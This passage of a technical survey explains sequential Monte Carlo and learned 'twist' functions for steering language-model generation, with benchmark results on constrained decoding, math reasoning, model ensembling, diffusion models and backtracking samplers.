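| Task | Masked sampling, one text | Rule in weights only, 10 particles | Mask and weights, 5 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL queries | 56.9% (1.07 s) | 59.6% (2.89 s) | 60.8% (5.33 s) |
| JSON | 78.1% (3.78 s) | 86.6% (6.31 s) | 90.3% (10.51 s) |
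| Planning goals | 18.0% (0.77 s) | 47.9% (3.20 s) | 52.8% (2.62 s) |
| Molecules | 0.568 (0.58 s) | 0.549 (2.04 s) | 0.568 (1.52 s) |
| Text patterns | 99.3% (0.13 s) | 79.6% (0.20 s) | 99.0% (0.36 s) |

Putting the rule into the proposal gave results at least as good with half the particles, though it took longer on three of the five tasks. When Lipkin and colleagues varied the number of particles, their method was usually more accurate for the same running time.

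The last two rows show no benefit from weighting over plain masked sampling. For molecules and text patterns, the rule allows a token only if some valid text can follow, so masking never reaches a dead end. The outputs can still appear in the wrong proportions, but a test that counts valid patterns can't detect this.

Software from this line of work is available in the GenLM Control library. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this library with small models to control which grammar appears in text for language learners.

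### Mathematical reasoning

A program can check whether code follows a grammar, but assessing a half-finished mathematical argument requires judgment. In *Rollout Roulette*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) weight particles using a process reward model, a neural network trained to score the steps of a solution. Each particle is a partial solution that grows by one step at a time. They argue that sampling handles an imperfect reward model better than search does, because search keeps whatever scores highest, including steps that the model overrates, while resampling gives lower-scoring steps some chance of surviving.

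They compared the method with best-of-N and with a form of beam search that runs several separate searches in parallel. Each method could generate 64 solutions per problem, and all used the same 7-billion-parameter judge. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | One answer | Best-of-N | Parallel beam search | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
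| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

The particle method improved on beam search most with the general-purpose Llama models, where beam search needed 4 to 16 times as many solutions to match it. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched the 87.0% score of o1-preview, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. But on the harder AIME 2024 competition, it solved 7 of 30 problems, while o1-preview solved 12.

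Counting solutions also understates the computation required, because the judge is seven times the size of the smallest model it guides and has to process every partial solution. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that running the judge can add considerable delay, and that settings such as temperature may need tuning for each kind of problem.

Their algorithm also departs from the target they define. In that target, a solution's weight is the product of its step scores, which lie between 0 and 1, but the algorithm resamples in proportion to the exponential of the score. A step scoring 0.9 would get 90 times the weight of one scoring 0.01 under the first rule, but only 2.4 times under the second. The second rule preserves more variety, which may help explain the good results, but it corresponds to a different target distribution, the base model tilted by the sum of all the step scores, with β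 = 1.

Even so, resampling doesn't fully protect against inaccurate scores. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that process reward models often score early steps too highly, so the particles converge on one approach too soon. Its method makes the resampling probabilities more equal when the particles have lost diversity.

### Combining several models

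The same algorithm can combine language models. For example, the target can be the product of a text's probabilities under two different prompts, which favors texts that are likely under both. The usual shortcut multiplies the next-token probabilities and rescales them at every step, which distorts the distribution over whole texts in the same way as masking does.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* with the small model GPT-2 and the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". The shortcut underrates "Carl Sagan" and overrates "a great guy", because each word of "a great guy" is a plausible next word under both prompts. They scored 200 completions with the shortcut and with the product of whole-text probabilities, then compared the scores with those from a prompt that asks for someone who is both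 a physicist and an author. The correlation was 0.090 for the shortcut and 0.958 for the product.

Besides the product, they tried the average, minimum and maximum of the models' probabilities. Sampling from the average is the same as sampling from a model picked at random, so its expected accuracy cannot exceed that of the better model. The product and the minimum favour texts to which both models give high probability, and they can do better than either model alone if the models tend to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones.

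In tests using ten particles with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, combining two prompts or two models usually beat the better of the pair, and the minimum did best overall. The main exception was MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Models with different vocabularies can split the same text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities cannot be combined directly. For these models, the particles grow one byte at a time.

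These experiments also test whether approximating the target more closely improves accuracy, on far more problems than the four that Loula and colleagues examined. For the product and the minimum, runs with a higher average log estimate of Z, which indicates a closer approximation, were mostly more accurate. For the average and the maximum, the relationship was weak and more often negative. Better sampling improves accuracy only when the target favours correct answers. It also takes more computation, since two models and ten particles require up to 20 sets of next-symbol probabilities at every step.

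### Looking ahead without training

Most of these systems score a partial text by what it already contains. *Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also estimates how well the text is likely to continue, by averaging the scores of two trial continuations. This requires no training, but the continuations use extra tokens, so the method applies them selectively. It runs ordinary sequential Monte Carlo with 16 particles, and when resampling produces copies with low rewards, it proposes a new ending for each. A Metropolis–Hastings test, which a later section explains, uses the trial continuations to accept or reject the new ending. This "rejuvenation" restores some of the variety that copying removes.

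The table shows accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, the programming test HumanEval and the science test GPQA. The GRPO model was trained on mathematics problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Best-of-N | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.2% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo with rewards | 71.0% | 78.7% | 32.3% |
| With lookahead and rejuvenation | 79.0% | 87.8% | 38.4% |
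| GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

The full method was also best or nearly best with the two other 7-billion-parameter models. The programming comparison is uneven because the sampler's reward came from running unit tests, which also determine the HumanEval score, while best-of-N ranked programs by the model's own probability. The paper credits the gain over ordinary sequential Monte Carlo to lookahead, but its comparison adds lookahead and rejuvenation at the same time, so either could be responsible.

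The method also mixes two targets. The main steps target a low-temperature version of the base model multiplied by the rewards, while the rejuvenation test uses the power distribution multiplied by the same rewards. These distributions differ, as explained in the first section, so adding particles does not guarantee convergence to either one. The method is therefore better supported for finding good answers than for sampling from a stated distribution.

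On 82 HumanEval problems, best-of-N and ordinary sequential Monte Carlo levelled off at 73% as computation increased, while the full method kept improving and reached 94% at about 144,000 tokens per problem. Trial continuations require this kind of computation again for every new problem, which is one reason to train a model to predict their average score instead.

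## How can a model learn which partial texts will succeed?

A network that reads the beginning of a text and predicts its final score can take the place of trial continuations. What it should predict follows from the target. The optimal twist of a partial text is the average potential of its completions when the base model writes them:

ψ*(x₁ … xₜ) = Σ p0(xₜ₊₁ … xₙ | x₁ … xₜ) φ(x₁ … xₙ), summed over all completions

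With a pass-or-fail test, the optimal twist ψ* of a partial text is the probability that the base model will complete it to a text that passes. In the toy model, where texts pass if they end in B, ψ*(A) is 0.1 and ψ*(B) is 0.5. The optimal twist of the empty text is Z, which is 0.18 here, and the optimal twist of a finished text is its potential.

### Why the optimal twist makes sampling exact

Grouping the completions by their first token gives a recursion:

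ψ*(x₁ … xₜ) = Σ p0(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) ψ*(x₁ … xₜ₊₁), summed over all next tokens

For the empty text in the toy model, this is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.18. The correct next-token rule from the first section multiplies each of the base model's next-token probabilities by ψ*(x₁ … xₜ)/ψ*(x₁ … xₜ₋₁).

Because of the recursion, the results add up to one at every step. When we multiply them along a text, the intermediate twists cancel, as the scores do in sequential Monte Carlo, and leave p0(x)φ(x)/Z, the target probability. So a program with the optimal twist can draw an exact sample by writing one text from left to right, with no particles or weights. In the toy model, it draws A and B as the first token in the ratio 0.08 to 0.10, so A comes up 44.4% of the time. The second token is then always B.

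Zhao and colleagues point out that only the ratios between the twists of partial texts of the same length matter. Twists of 1 and 5 for A and B work as well as 0.1 and 0.5. A network can therefore learn a useful twist without knowing Z, which may be one in a million.

### The twist as a value function

For the reward-tilted model, where φ = exp(r/β), it helps to take logarithms. If V = β log ψ*, the recursion becomes

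V(x₁ … xₜ) = β log Σ p0(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) exp(V(x₁ … xₜ₊₁)/β)

Reinforcement learning researchers call V the soft value function and this equation a soft Bellman equation. V is the highest achievable value of the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model over the rest of the text.

With a reward of 1 for ending in B and β = 0.455, the optimal twists are 1.8 after A and 5 after B, so the soft values are 0.27 and 0.73. The soft value of the empty text is 0.406, the maximum of J found earlier. The base model's average rewards after A and B are lower, at 0.1 and 0.5, because soft values apply when the rest of the text is also steered. The soft values fall towards these averages as β grows, and rise towards 1 as β shrinks, since the text can still end in B after either beginning.

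Many reinforcement learning algorithms train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how good the resulting situation is. In Zhao and colleagues' sampler, the proposal serves as the actor and the twist as the critic. PPO also trains a value network, which developers usually discard after training. In 2023, Liu and colleagues kept this network and used it to guide a tree search while the model generated text.

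In their 2023 work on controlled decoding, Mudgal and colleagues described the same number another way. They treated φ itself as the reward and ψ* as the ordinary average of φ under a fixed base model. They called the networks that estimate ψ* prefix scorers.

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves that every next-token model corresponds to an energy model over whole texts, and vice versa. The network's raw score for a token equals a reward for that token plus the soft value of the text that results. Computing the energy from the next-token model takes time proportional to the length of the text. Computing the next-token model explicitly from the energy takes exponential time, which is why people learn twists instead of computing them.

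Bachmann and Nagarajan argued in 2024 that next-token training is too short-sighted to teach planning. Blondel and colleagues reply that the best possible next-token model already accounts for the future, so any failure to plan must come from not reaching that model. But their proof assumes a model that can represent any function. A real network has to compute the value of every possible continuation from the text so far, which they acknowledge may be much harder than scoring a finished text. Their experiments used synthetic models small enough for Z to be computed exactly.

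### The twist-induced proposal

A learned twist ψ won't satisfy the recursion exactly, so p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)ψ(x₁ … xₜ)/ψ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁) no longer adds up to one over the next tokens. Dividing by the actual sum gives what Zhao and colleagues call the twist-induced proposal:

q(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) = p0(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ψ(x₁ … xₜ) / Σ p0(y | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ψ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁ y), summed over all tokens y

If we put this proposal into the weight formula of sequential Monte Carlo, the terms for the drawn token cancel. The weight is the sum in the proposal's denominator divided by ψ(x₁ … xₜ₋₁), whichever token the program draws. The one-step weight therefore has zero variance for a given beginning, and no proposal can have lower variance. In the toy model with exact twists, drawing the first token from the base model gives weights of 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, while the twist-induced proposal gives 0.18 for both.

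The weights still correct for a bad twist. Suppose a network has learned 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The proposal then starts two thirds of its texts with A, which is too many. At the second step, texts that start with A get a weight of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 and the others get 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Multiplying each group's share by its weight and normalizing gives 44.4% and 55.6%, the correct split. Without the weights, the proposal would produce AB 67% of the time.

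The sum over the vocabulary takes little computation if the twist network outputs a value for every possible next token at once, as a language model does with its probabilities. The last token is harder, because the true potential φ may come from a separate classifier that would take too long to run on 50,000 possible endings. Zhao and colleagues use a learned approximation of φ to draw the last token and apply the real φ only to the finished texts. The guarantee also covers only one step. If the program resamples every five tokens, the best proposal would require summing over all possible five-token continuations, and there are far too many.

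In a test on rare toxic stories, the choice of proposal mattered more than resampling. Learned twists worked when the base model was the proposal, but a proposal built from the twists reached the same accuracy with orders of magnitude fewer particles. With that proposal, resampling made no difference because the proposal already contained the twists' information.

### Five ways to learn a twist

The table compares the main training losses. In it, s is a partial text, x is a finished text that starts with s, and sy is s followed by the token y.

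| Method | Loss to minimise | Texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-error prefix scorer | (φ(x) − ψ(s))² | Completions by the base model |
| FUDGE | −φ(x) log ψ(s) − (1 − φ(x)) log(1 − ψ(s)) | Completions by the base model |
| Soft Q-learning | (log Σ p0(y given s) ψ(sy) − log ψ(s))², and (log φ(x) − log ψ(x))² at the end | Any texts |
| SIXO | Error in telling beginnings of target texts from beginnings of base-model texts | Target texts and base-model texts |
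| Contrastive twist learning | Forward KL from the target's beginnings to those the twist implies | Target texts and texts weighted by the current twist |

The first two methods have the base model finish each text, then learn to predict the score. Of 100 texts from the toy model, about 80 start with A and 8 of those pass, while about 20 start with B and 10 of those pass, so the predictions settle near 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. FUDGE, which Yang and Klein introduced in 2021, treats this as a classification problem and needs potentials between 0 and 1. Squared error works with any potential, but it measures absolute differences, whereas sampling depends on ratios. If two beginnings have true values of 0.001 and 0.01, predicting 0.005 for both adds only about 0.00002 to the average loss but misses the tenfold difference between them. Both methods learn little when success is rare, because if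 one text in 100,000 passes, 10,000 completions will probably all fail and get the same score.

Soft Q-learning instead enforces the recursion by adjusting the twist of each partial text to match the average twist one token later, which it holds fixed during the update. It doesn't need target texts, and the partial texts can come from any source. But information about the potential enters only at the end of a text and has to propagate back to the beginning, and any error in a later twist carries over into the training targets for earlier ones. Also, with a pass-or-fail test, log φ is minus infinity for every failure, so one has to soften the test first.

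SIXO, from Lawson and colleagues in 2022, trains a classifier to tell whether a beginning comes from the target or from the base model, instead of predicting a score. The best classifier's odds in favor of the target are proportional to the optimal twist. In the toy model, the target starts with A 44.4% of the time and the base model 80% of the time, so the odds for A are 0.56. The odds for B are 2.78, five times as high, which matches the ratio of the optimal twists.

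Zhao and colleagues' own method, contrastive twist learning, raises log ψ for beginnings of target texts and lowers it for beginnings that are likely under the current twist. If the toy model's twists start out equal, the push on A is 0.444 − 0.8 = −0.356 and the push on B is +0.356. Both reach zero once B's twist is five times A's. Zhao and colleagues chose the forward KL because it penalizes a twist that gives too little weight to beginnings of target texts, which makes the sampler less likely to drop a good text because of an early mistake. One weakness is that the method has to approximate the texts used to lower log ψ, whereas SIXO can draw them directly from the base model.

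The last two methods need samples from the target distribution. Rejection sampling supplies exact ones if the base model succeeds often enough. Otherwise, one can run the sampler with the current twist and weight the finished texts by their real potential, but training then misses any successes the sampler never finds. For infilling, exact samples are easy to get. Zhao and colleagues let the base model write 25 tokens and treated the last 10 as the given ending, which makes the first 15 an exact sample from the target for that ending. Their network takes the ending as an extra input, so one twist function works for every ending.

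In a comparison reported in a later section, contrastive learning produced the best learned twists on two tasks and SIXO did on the third. Even a perfect twist gives the wrong distribution if the program always keeps the highest-scoring candidate, as some versions of controlled decoding do. In the toy model, always picking whichever first token has the highest twist would produce only BB.

### Mathematical reasoning

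*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) applied contrastive twist learning to whole steps of a solution. The target was the base model filtered for correct final answers, so training required no human judgments of individual steps. Each step contains many tokens, so summing over all possible next steps was infeasible, and the method drew steps from the base model instead of a twist-induced proposal.

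With the base model as proposal, the success probability is no longer the best twist. Its square root is provably better, in the sense that it minimises the variance of the next weight. In the toy model, suppose the sampler resamples many particles after the first token. With the success probabilities as twists, 44% of the particles then start with A, but only a tenth of those pass. Each surviving AB gets a weight of 10, and each BB gets 2. With the square roots as twists (0.32 for A and 0.71 for B), 64% start with A, and the weights are 3.2 for AB and 1.4 for BB. The number of particles per effective sample falls from 5.6 to 4.8. The rule is greedy, because it picks the best twist for each step given the next twist instead of optimising all the twists together. In tests with Llemma-7B, the square root also worked better than the probability.

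For each problem, the program wrote 240 solutions and chose an answer by vote, either counting solutions equally or weighting them by a verifier's score. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two 7-billion-parameter models that Feng and colleagues had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The third row shows the best result from three verifiers for each column.

| Method | Llemma, GSM8K | Llemma, MATH500 | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH500 |
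|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Equal vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Weighted vote, best other verifier | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Twisted sampling, equal vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Twisted sampling, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

The two equal-vote rows isolate the effect of the sampling, which adds between 2.8 and 5.6 points. The full method's largest gain over the best other verifier was with DeepSeek on the harder problems, where it solved 28 more of the 500. Feng and colleagues resampled at most five times per solution, because steps vary in length and particles that finish a step early have to wait for the others.

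They also explain why multiplying a verifier's step scores can go wrong. If each score estimates the chance of eventual success, a ten-step solution that scores 0.9 at every step gets a product of 0.35, while a three-step solution with the same scores gets 0.73. The product favours short solutions, and it consistently did badly with such verifiers in their tests. Twisted sampling instead multiplies the ratios of successive scores, so the intermediate scores cancel and length doesn't matter.

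### Targets the base model rarely reaches

A twist is hardest to learn when success is rare, which is also when it would help most. Kim, Nam and Lee (2025), in *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, tried to reduce this difficulty by moving the base model closer to the target in stages. They used TinyStories-33M and a potential equal to a classifier's probability of toxicity raised to the tenth power, equivalent to a reward of log p(toxic) with β = 0.1. Rejection sampling from the base model accepted only 0.06% of stories. The accepted stories had an average toxicity of 0.913, compared with 0.010 for the base model.

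The method first learns a twist by contrastive learning and runs the sampler. It then fine-tunes the base model on the resulting stories, learns a new twist for the fine-tuned model, and repeats. To keep the target the same, the potential has to change with the model. If p′ is the fine-tuned model, the new potential is p0(x)φ(x)/p′(x), so that p′ times the new potential is still p0(x)φ(x). For example, if the fine-tuned toy model writes AB and BB 40% of the time each, their potentials become 0.08/0.4 = 0.2 and 0.10/0.4 = 0.25, and the target is still 44% AB and 56% BB.

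With 50 particles, the stories moved closer to the target's levels of toxicity and variety with each round, and did better than stories from models fine-tuned directly with DPO (direct preference optimisation) or GRPO. Later rounds needed fewer particles. The forward KL from the target to the twist-induced proposal fell from 7.97 to 7.03 after the first round and barely changed after the second, at 7.02.

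The acceptance rate makes those divergences less impressive. At a rate of 0.06%, the target makes no story more than about 1,700 times as likely as the base model does, so the base model is at most 7.4 nats from the target. By this measure, the first learned proposal was worse than the base model, and the later ones may not have been much better than it. The stories could still have improved, because a proposal that often writes toxic stories, but only some of the kinds in the target, would produce these results. Kim and colleagues used a small network for the twist because the sampler has to run it at every token, and a larger one might miss fewer kinds of story.

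### Models that do not write from left to right

Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks over several rounds, so a particle is a partly filled text. Its optimal twist is the average potential of the texts that the model would make from it. The weights still use the ratio of the new twist to the old one. But no program can build the twist-induced proposal by summing over every possible result of a round, because one round can fill many blanks at once and the number of possible results grows exponentially with the number of blanks.

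Luo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, avoid the problem by not using a twist. Masked diffusion models usually keep only the tokens they are most confident about in each round, which can commit them to a poor text early. Luo and colleagues run several texts in parallel and multiply each text's weight by the model's probabilities for the tokens it has just kept. In a left-to-right model, this rule would weight each text by p0(x) and so target the power distribution with α = 2. In a diffusion model, the weight also depends on the order in which the blanks are filled. The program returns the text with the highest final weight, so it is closer to search than to sampling from a target distribution.

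Using four particles, the method raised average accuracy on two mathematics and two programming tests from 49.4% to 53.0% with LLaDA-1.5 and from 51.8% to 56.4% with Dream-7B, for texts of up to 512 tokens. Gains on individual tests ranged from 0 to 8.6 percentage points. For free writing with the smaller model MDLM, perplexity fell from 46.8 to 25.8 at 1,024 tokens, compared with 14.1 for a left-to-right model. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, here GPT-2 Large, predicts the text. Selecting texts that have high probability under the method's own model should lower perplexity almost automatically, so the accuracy gains are better evidence. However, Luo and colleagues report entropy figures suggesting that the texts did not simply become repetitive.

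*Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth, 2026) uses a twist for an outside reward without training a network to estimate it. A diffusion model already guesses the whole finished text in each round, and the method scores such guesses with the reward. To approximate the twist-induced proposal, the program draws several candidates for each particle's next state, weights each by its new twist divided by the old one, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The average of the candidates' weights becomes the particle's weight. In a "fully adapted" version, the program computes these averages before it resamples, so that copies of a particle can continue with different candidates.

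They also correct an earlier algorithm, from a 2025 tutorial by Uehara and colleagues, which weighted candidates by the new twist without dividing by the old one. The intermediate twists then multiply together instead of cancelling, much like the step scores in mathematics, and adding particles does not remove the error. In the toy model, with the base model as proposal, this mistake would produce AB 14% of the time instead of 44%.

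The table shows results for MDLM with β = 0.1, four particles and eight candidates per particle. Each row averages 150 texts of 100 tokens. One experiment rewarded toxicity, as a test of control, and the other rewarded low perplexity.

| Method | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 85.3 |
| Best-of-N | 2.2% | 55.5 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo, base model as proposal | 25% | 49.0 |
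| Nested | 39% | 42.3 |
| Nested, fully adapted | 40% | 42.9 |

The two nested versions perform almost equally here, but they differ on longer texts. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues repeated the toxicity test with eight particles and varied how many tokens the reward covered. As that number rose from 50 to 300, the share of toxic texts fell from 57% to 29% for ordinary sequential Monte Carlo and from 70% to 30% for the simpler nested version, but only from 68% to 47% for the fully adapted nested version.

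## What happens when the learned guidance is wrong?

Many systems draw each token from the twist-induced proposal of the previous section but leave out the weights that would correct a wrong twist. Token masking works this way, and so does most decoding guided by a process verifier, a model that scores unfinished texts. This method samples from the target if the twist is exact, but when the twist is learned, errors too small to notice at any single token can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues give two examples of this.

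### A small bias at every token

Suppose the base model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a text passes if it contains no c. The target then gives equal probability to every string of H letters that uses only a and b. After h letters without a c, the exact twist is (2/3)^(H−h), the probability that the remaining letters also contain no c. The learned twist is the same, except that it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is an a.

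Token-by-token guidance never produces a c, so every text passes. But it produces a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), or 52.4% for ε = 0.1, instead of 1/2. The expected number of a's is therefore too high by about εH/4, with a standard deviation of √H/2. The excess grows faster with H than the standard deviation does, so the total variation distance from the target is of order min(ε√H, 1). The table gives approximate values for ε = 0.1.

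| Letters | Expected a's, target | Expected a's, guided | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 0.98 |

The twist is never wrong by more than 10%, however long the text.

### Guidance that arrives one token late

In the other example, the base model writes H random bits, the reward is the share of ones, and β = 1/H, so the potential is exp(number of ones). In the target, each bit is a 1 with probability e/(1 + e) = 73.1%. The learned twist of a text is the exact twist of the same text without its last bit. The learned twist is always within a factor of 1.9 of the exact twist of the full text.

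When the sampler chooses the next bit, 0 and 1 get the same score because the score doesn't depend on that bit. The guidance therefore has no effect, and the output is the base model's, with 50% ones. The objective J from the section on reinforcement learning is 0.50, compared with 0.62 for the target. The next score does show whether the last bit was a good choice, but only after the sampler has made it.

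Real verifiers may well behave like this, because a finished step is often easier to judge than an unfinished one. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with blocks of four or five bits, in which the last bit of each block is the parity of the others and has to be 0. Networks quickly learned to recognise a bad block once it was complete, but took much longer to recognise it one bit earlier, when the sampler still had a choice. Between those two points in training, token-by-token guidance gets each block right about half the time, so it completes ten blocks without a mistake in about one attempt in a thousand.

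### Why some wrong twists do no such damage

Neither of these twists satisfies the recursion from the previous section, in which a partial text's twist equals the average twist one token later. If a twist does satisfy it, token-by-token guidance samples exactly from the target whose potential is the twist's value on finished texts. If that potential is within a factor of 1 + ε of the intended one, every text's probability is within a factor of (1 + ε)² of its intended value, regardless of the text's length.

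This rules out the drift in the letters example. A twist that satisfied the recursion and favoured a by 10% at every letter would score 100 a's about 14,000 times as high as 100 b's, so it couldn't also be within 10% of the truth.

One way to guarantee that the recursion holds is to define the twist as q(s)/p0(s), the ratio of two language models' probabilities for the partial text s. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this property explains the earlier observation that implicitly learned value functions guide the choice of individual tokens better than those trained directly to predict a score. But guiding p0 with this ratio is the same as sampling from q, so one still has to train q to resemble the target.

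### Deleting tokens

Rohatgi and colleagues' own remedy, VGB (value-guided sampling with backtracking), keeps the ordinary twist but lets the sampler change its mind. It adapts a random walk that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to combinatorial problems. At each step the program has a partial text s and does the following:

1. It gives deletion of the last token a weight of ψ(s), or 0 if s is empty.
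2. It gives each possible next token y a weight of p0(y given s) ψ(sy), or 0 if the text is already complete.
3. It picks one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight.

For finished texts, ψ is the real potential φ. The analysed version of the program also stays where it is half the time, to prevent the walk from oscillating.

This works because the walk moves on a weighted tree of partial texts. Each text is linked to the same text plus one token, and the link between s and sy has weight p0(sy)ψ(sy). Under the rules above, the walk chooses among the links at its current position in proportion to their weights. In the long run, it visits each position in proportion to the total weight of that position's links. A finished text has only one link, of weight p0(x)φ(x), so the walk visits finished texts in exactly the target's proportions. The learned twists affect only how much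 time it spends on unfinished texts.

In the toy model from the previous section, the wrong twists are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. From the empty text, the walk moves to A two thirds of the time. From A, it goes back with probability 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 67% and otherwise moves on to AB. From B, it goes back only 44% of the time. The link weights of AB and BB are 0.08 and 0.10, so over a long walk the two texts appear in the correct ratio, 44.4% to 55.6%.

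### What the theorems promise

The main guarantee assumes that the program can compute φ exactly for finished texts and that the learned twist of every partial text is within a factor of 1 + ε of the exact one. The walk then needs on the order of

H² (1 + ε)⁴ log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring logarithms of H, for its finished texts to come within a total variation distance δ of the target. It may stop on an unfinished text, since the chance of ending on a finished one is only guaranteed to be at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Rerunning until it does raises the cost to about H³, and making the walk linger on finished texts brings it back to H². Both failure examples meet the assumption, with ε = 0.1 and ε = 1.

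The twist can be wrong by a constant factor everywhere without affecting the final distribution. Without an exact φ, convergence to the target is impossible, but a second theorem shows that errors still don't compound. This theorem requires less accuracy, because the error ratios only have to be small on average over beginnings of target texts, but it guarantees only coverage. Except for a fraction δ of the target's texts, VGB produces each text at no less than δ/(48H(1 + ε)²) of its proper frequency. With H = 100 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, a text can be up to 192,000 times rarer than it should be. The number of steps grows as H⁵, though Rohatgi and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the exponent.

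Training may not produce twists that meet either assumption. Regression usually guarantees only a small absolute error, averaged over the base model's texts. Suppose only one 40-bit string passes, and the learned twist is 0 for the first 20 bits and exact afterwards. Its error is never more than one in a million, yet a sampler has to guess the first 20 bits without guidance. A small relative error, averaged over the same texts, isn't enough either, because the target may put most of its probability on beginnings that the base model almost never generates.

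If the absolute error is small compared with Z, a partial fix is to add a constant of about that size to every twist. This satisfies the weaker assumption but requires an estimate of Z.

### How VGB performs

The most detailed experiment uses strings of balanced brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small transformer mostly on square brackets, then gave it an opening of only round brackets, which it completed correctly 2.8% of the time. They trained a twist on 10,000 of its completions. The table compares 3,000 completions from each method. None of the methods could check the finished string.

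| Method | Correct | Different correct completions | Steps per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates at each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Weighted choice among 32 blocks of 8 tokens | 69.3% | 132 | 544 |
| VGB | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| VGB with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

VGB combines high accuracy with variety, which neither kind of block method did. The momentum version, which makes the walk less likely to reverse direction, is much faster. But a program can easily check whether brackets balance, so one could instead repeat token-by-token guidance until it succeeded, which would take about 29 steps on average.

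The case for VGB then depends on whether its correct texts appear in the right proportions. One test gave each method the real check at the last token and compared where opening brackets occurred in its texts with where they occur in the target. VGB had a lower error than token-by-token guidance on all 12 openings, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The momentum version lost this advantage. Plain rejection sampling from the base model has no such error, but it took about 600 steps per text, compared with about 420 for VGB. VGB would save more steps on tasks where the base model succeeds less often.

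The remaining bias may arise partly because the experiments stopped the walk at the first finished text, while the theorems describe a walk of fixed length. In the toy model with the wrong twists, stopping there produces AB 54.5% of the time, about halfway between the 66.7% from token-by-token guidance and the correct 44.4%.

The gains were smaller with real language. The 500-million-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function, and the researchers compared 1,000 valid ones from each method with the target. VGB's error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8, versus 92.2 for token-by-token guidance, a gap of about two standard errors. The two methods hardly differed in their mix of data types or share of distinct answers (37.4% and 37.0%). VGB also produced valid test cases more often without a final check, but that advantage disappeared when the twist network used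 only the model's internal state at the last token instead of an average over all tokens.

Backtracking can also help without a trained twist. The same model was asked to write 32 tokens without the letter "e", and succeeded on its own in 6 of 10,000 attempts. Masking every token that contains an "e" ensures success but produces words like "hamburgars". VGB instead used a twist equal to α^(tokens left) while the text contained no "e" and 0 once an "e" appeared, with α between 0.1 and 0.5. When GPT-4o-mini was asked which of two texts was more coherent, it preferred VGB's across a broad range of α.

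### Errors from one step to the next

Rohatgi and colleagues left open whether sequential Monte Carlo has comparable guarantees. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) answers this for a different measure of error, the Bellman error, which compares the learned twist with itself one step later rather than with the exact twist. It is the smallest ε for which ψ(s) and the average of ψ(sy) over the base model's next steps y are always within a factor of 1 + ε of each other, and it is zero when the twist satisfies the recursion.

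For a text of T steps, they prove that token-by-token guidance has a total variation distance of at most 2Tε from the target. For sequential Monte Carlo that draws from the base model, a distance of δ is guaranteed with

N = L⁶ T (1 + ε)^(6(T−1)) / (2δ)

particles, where L is the largest factor by which the twist can change in one step. With 100 steps, the power of 1 + ε is about 1.8 for ε = 0.001, 370 for ε = 0.01 and 4 × 10²⁴ for ε = 0.1. So the guarantee is practical only if the Bellman error is around 1/T or less, in which case the total work is of order L⁶T²/δ. Zhu and Lu also prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. Any sampler that can only draw next steps and query the twist needs at least on the order of (1 + ε)^(2T/3) operations in the worst case.

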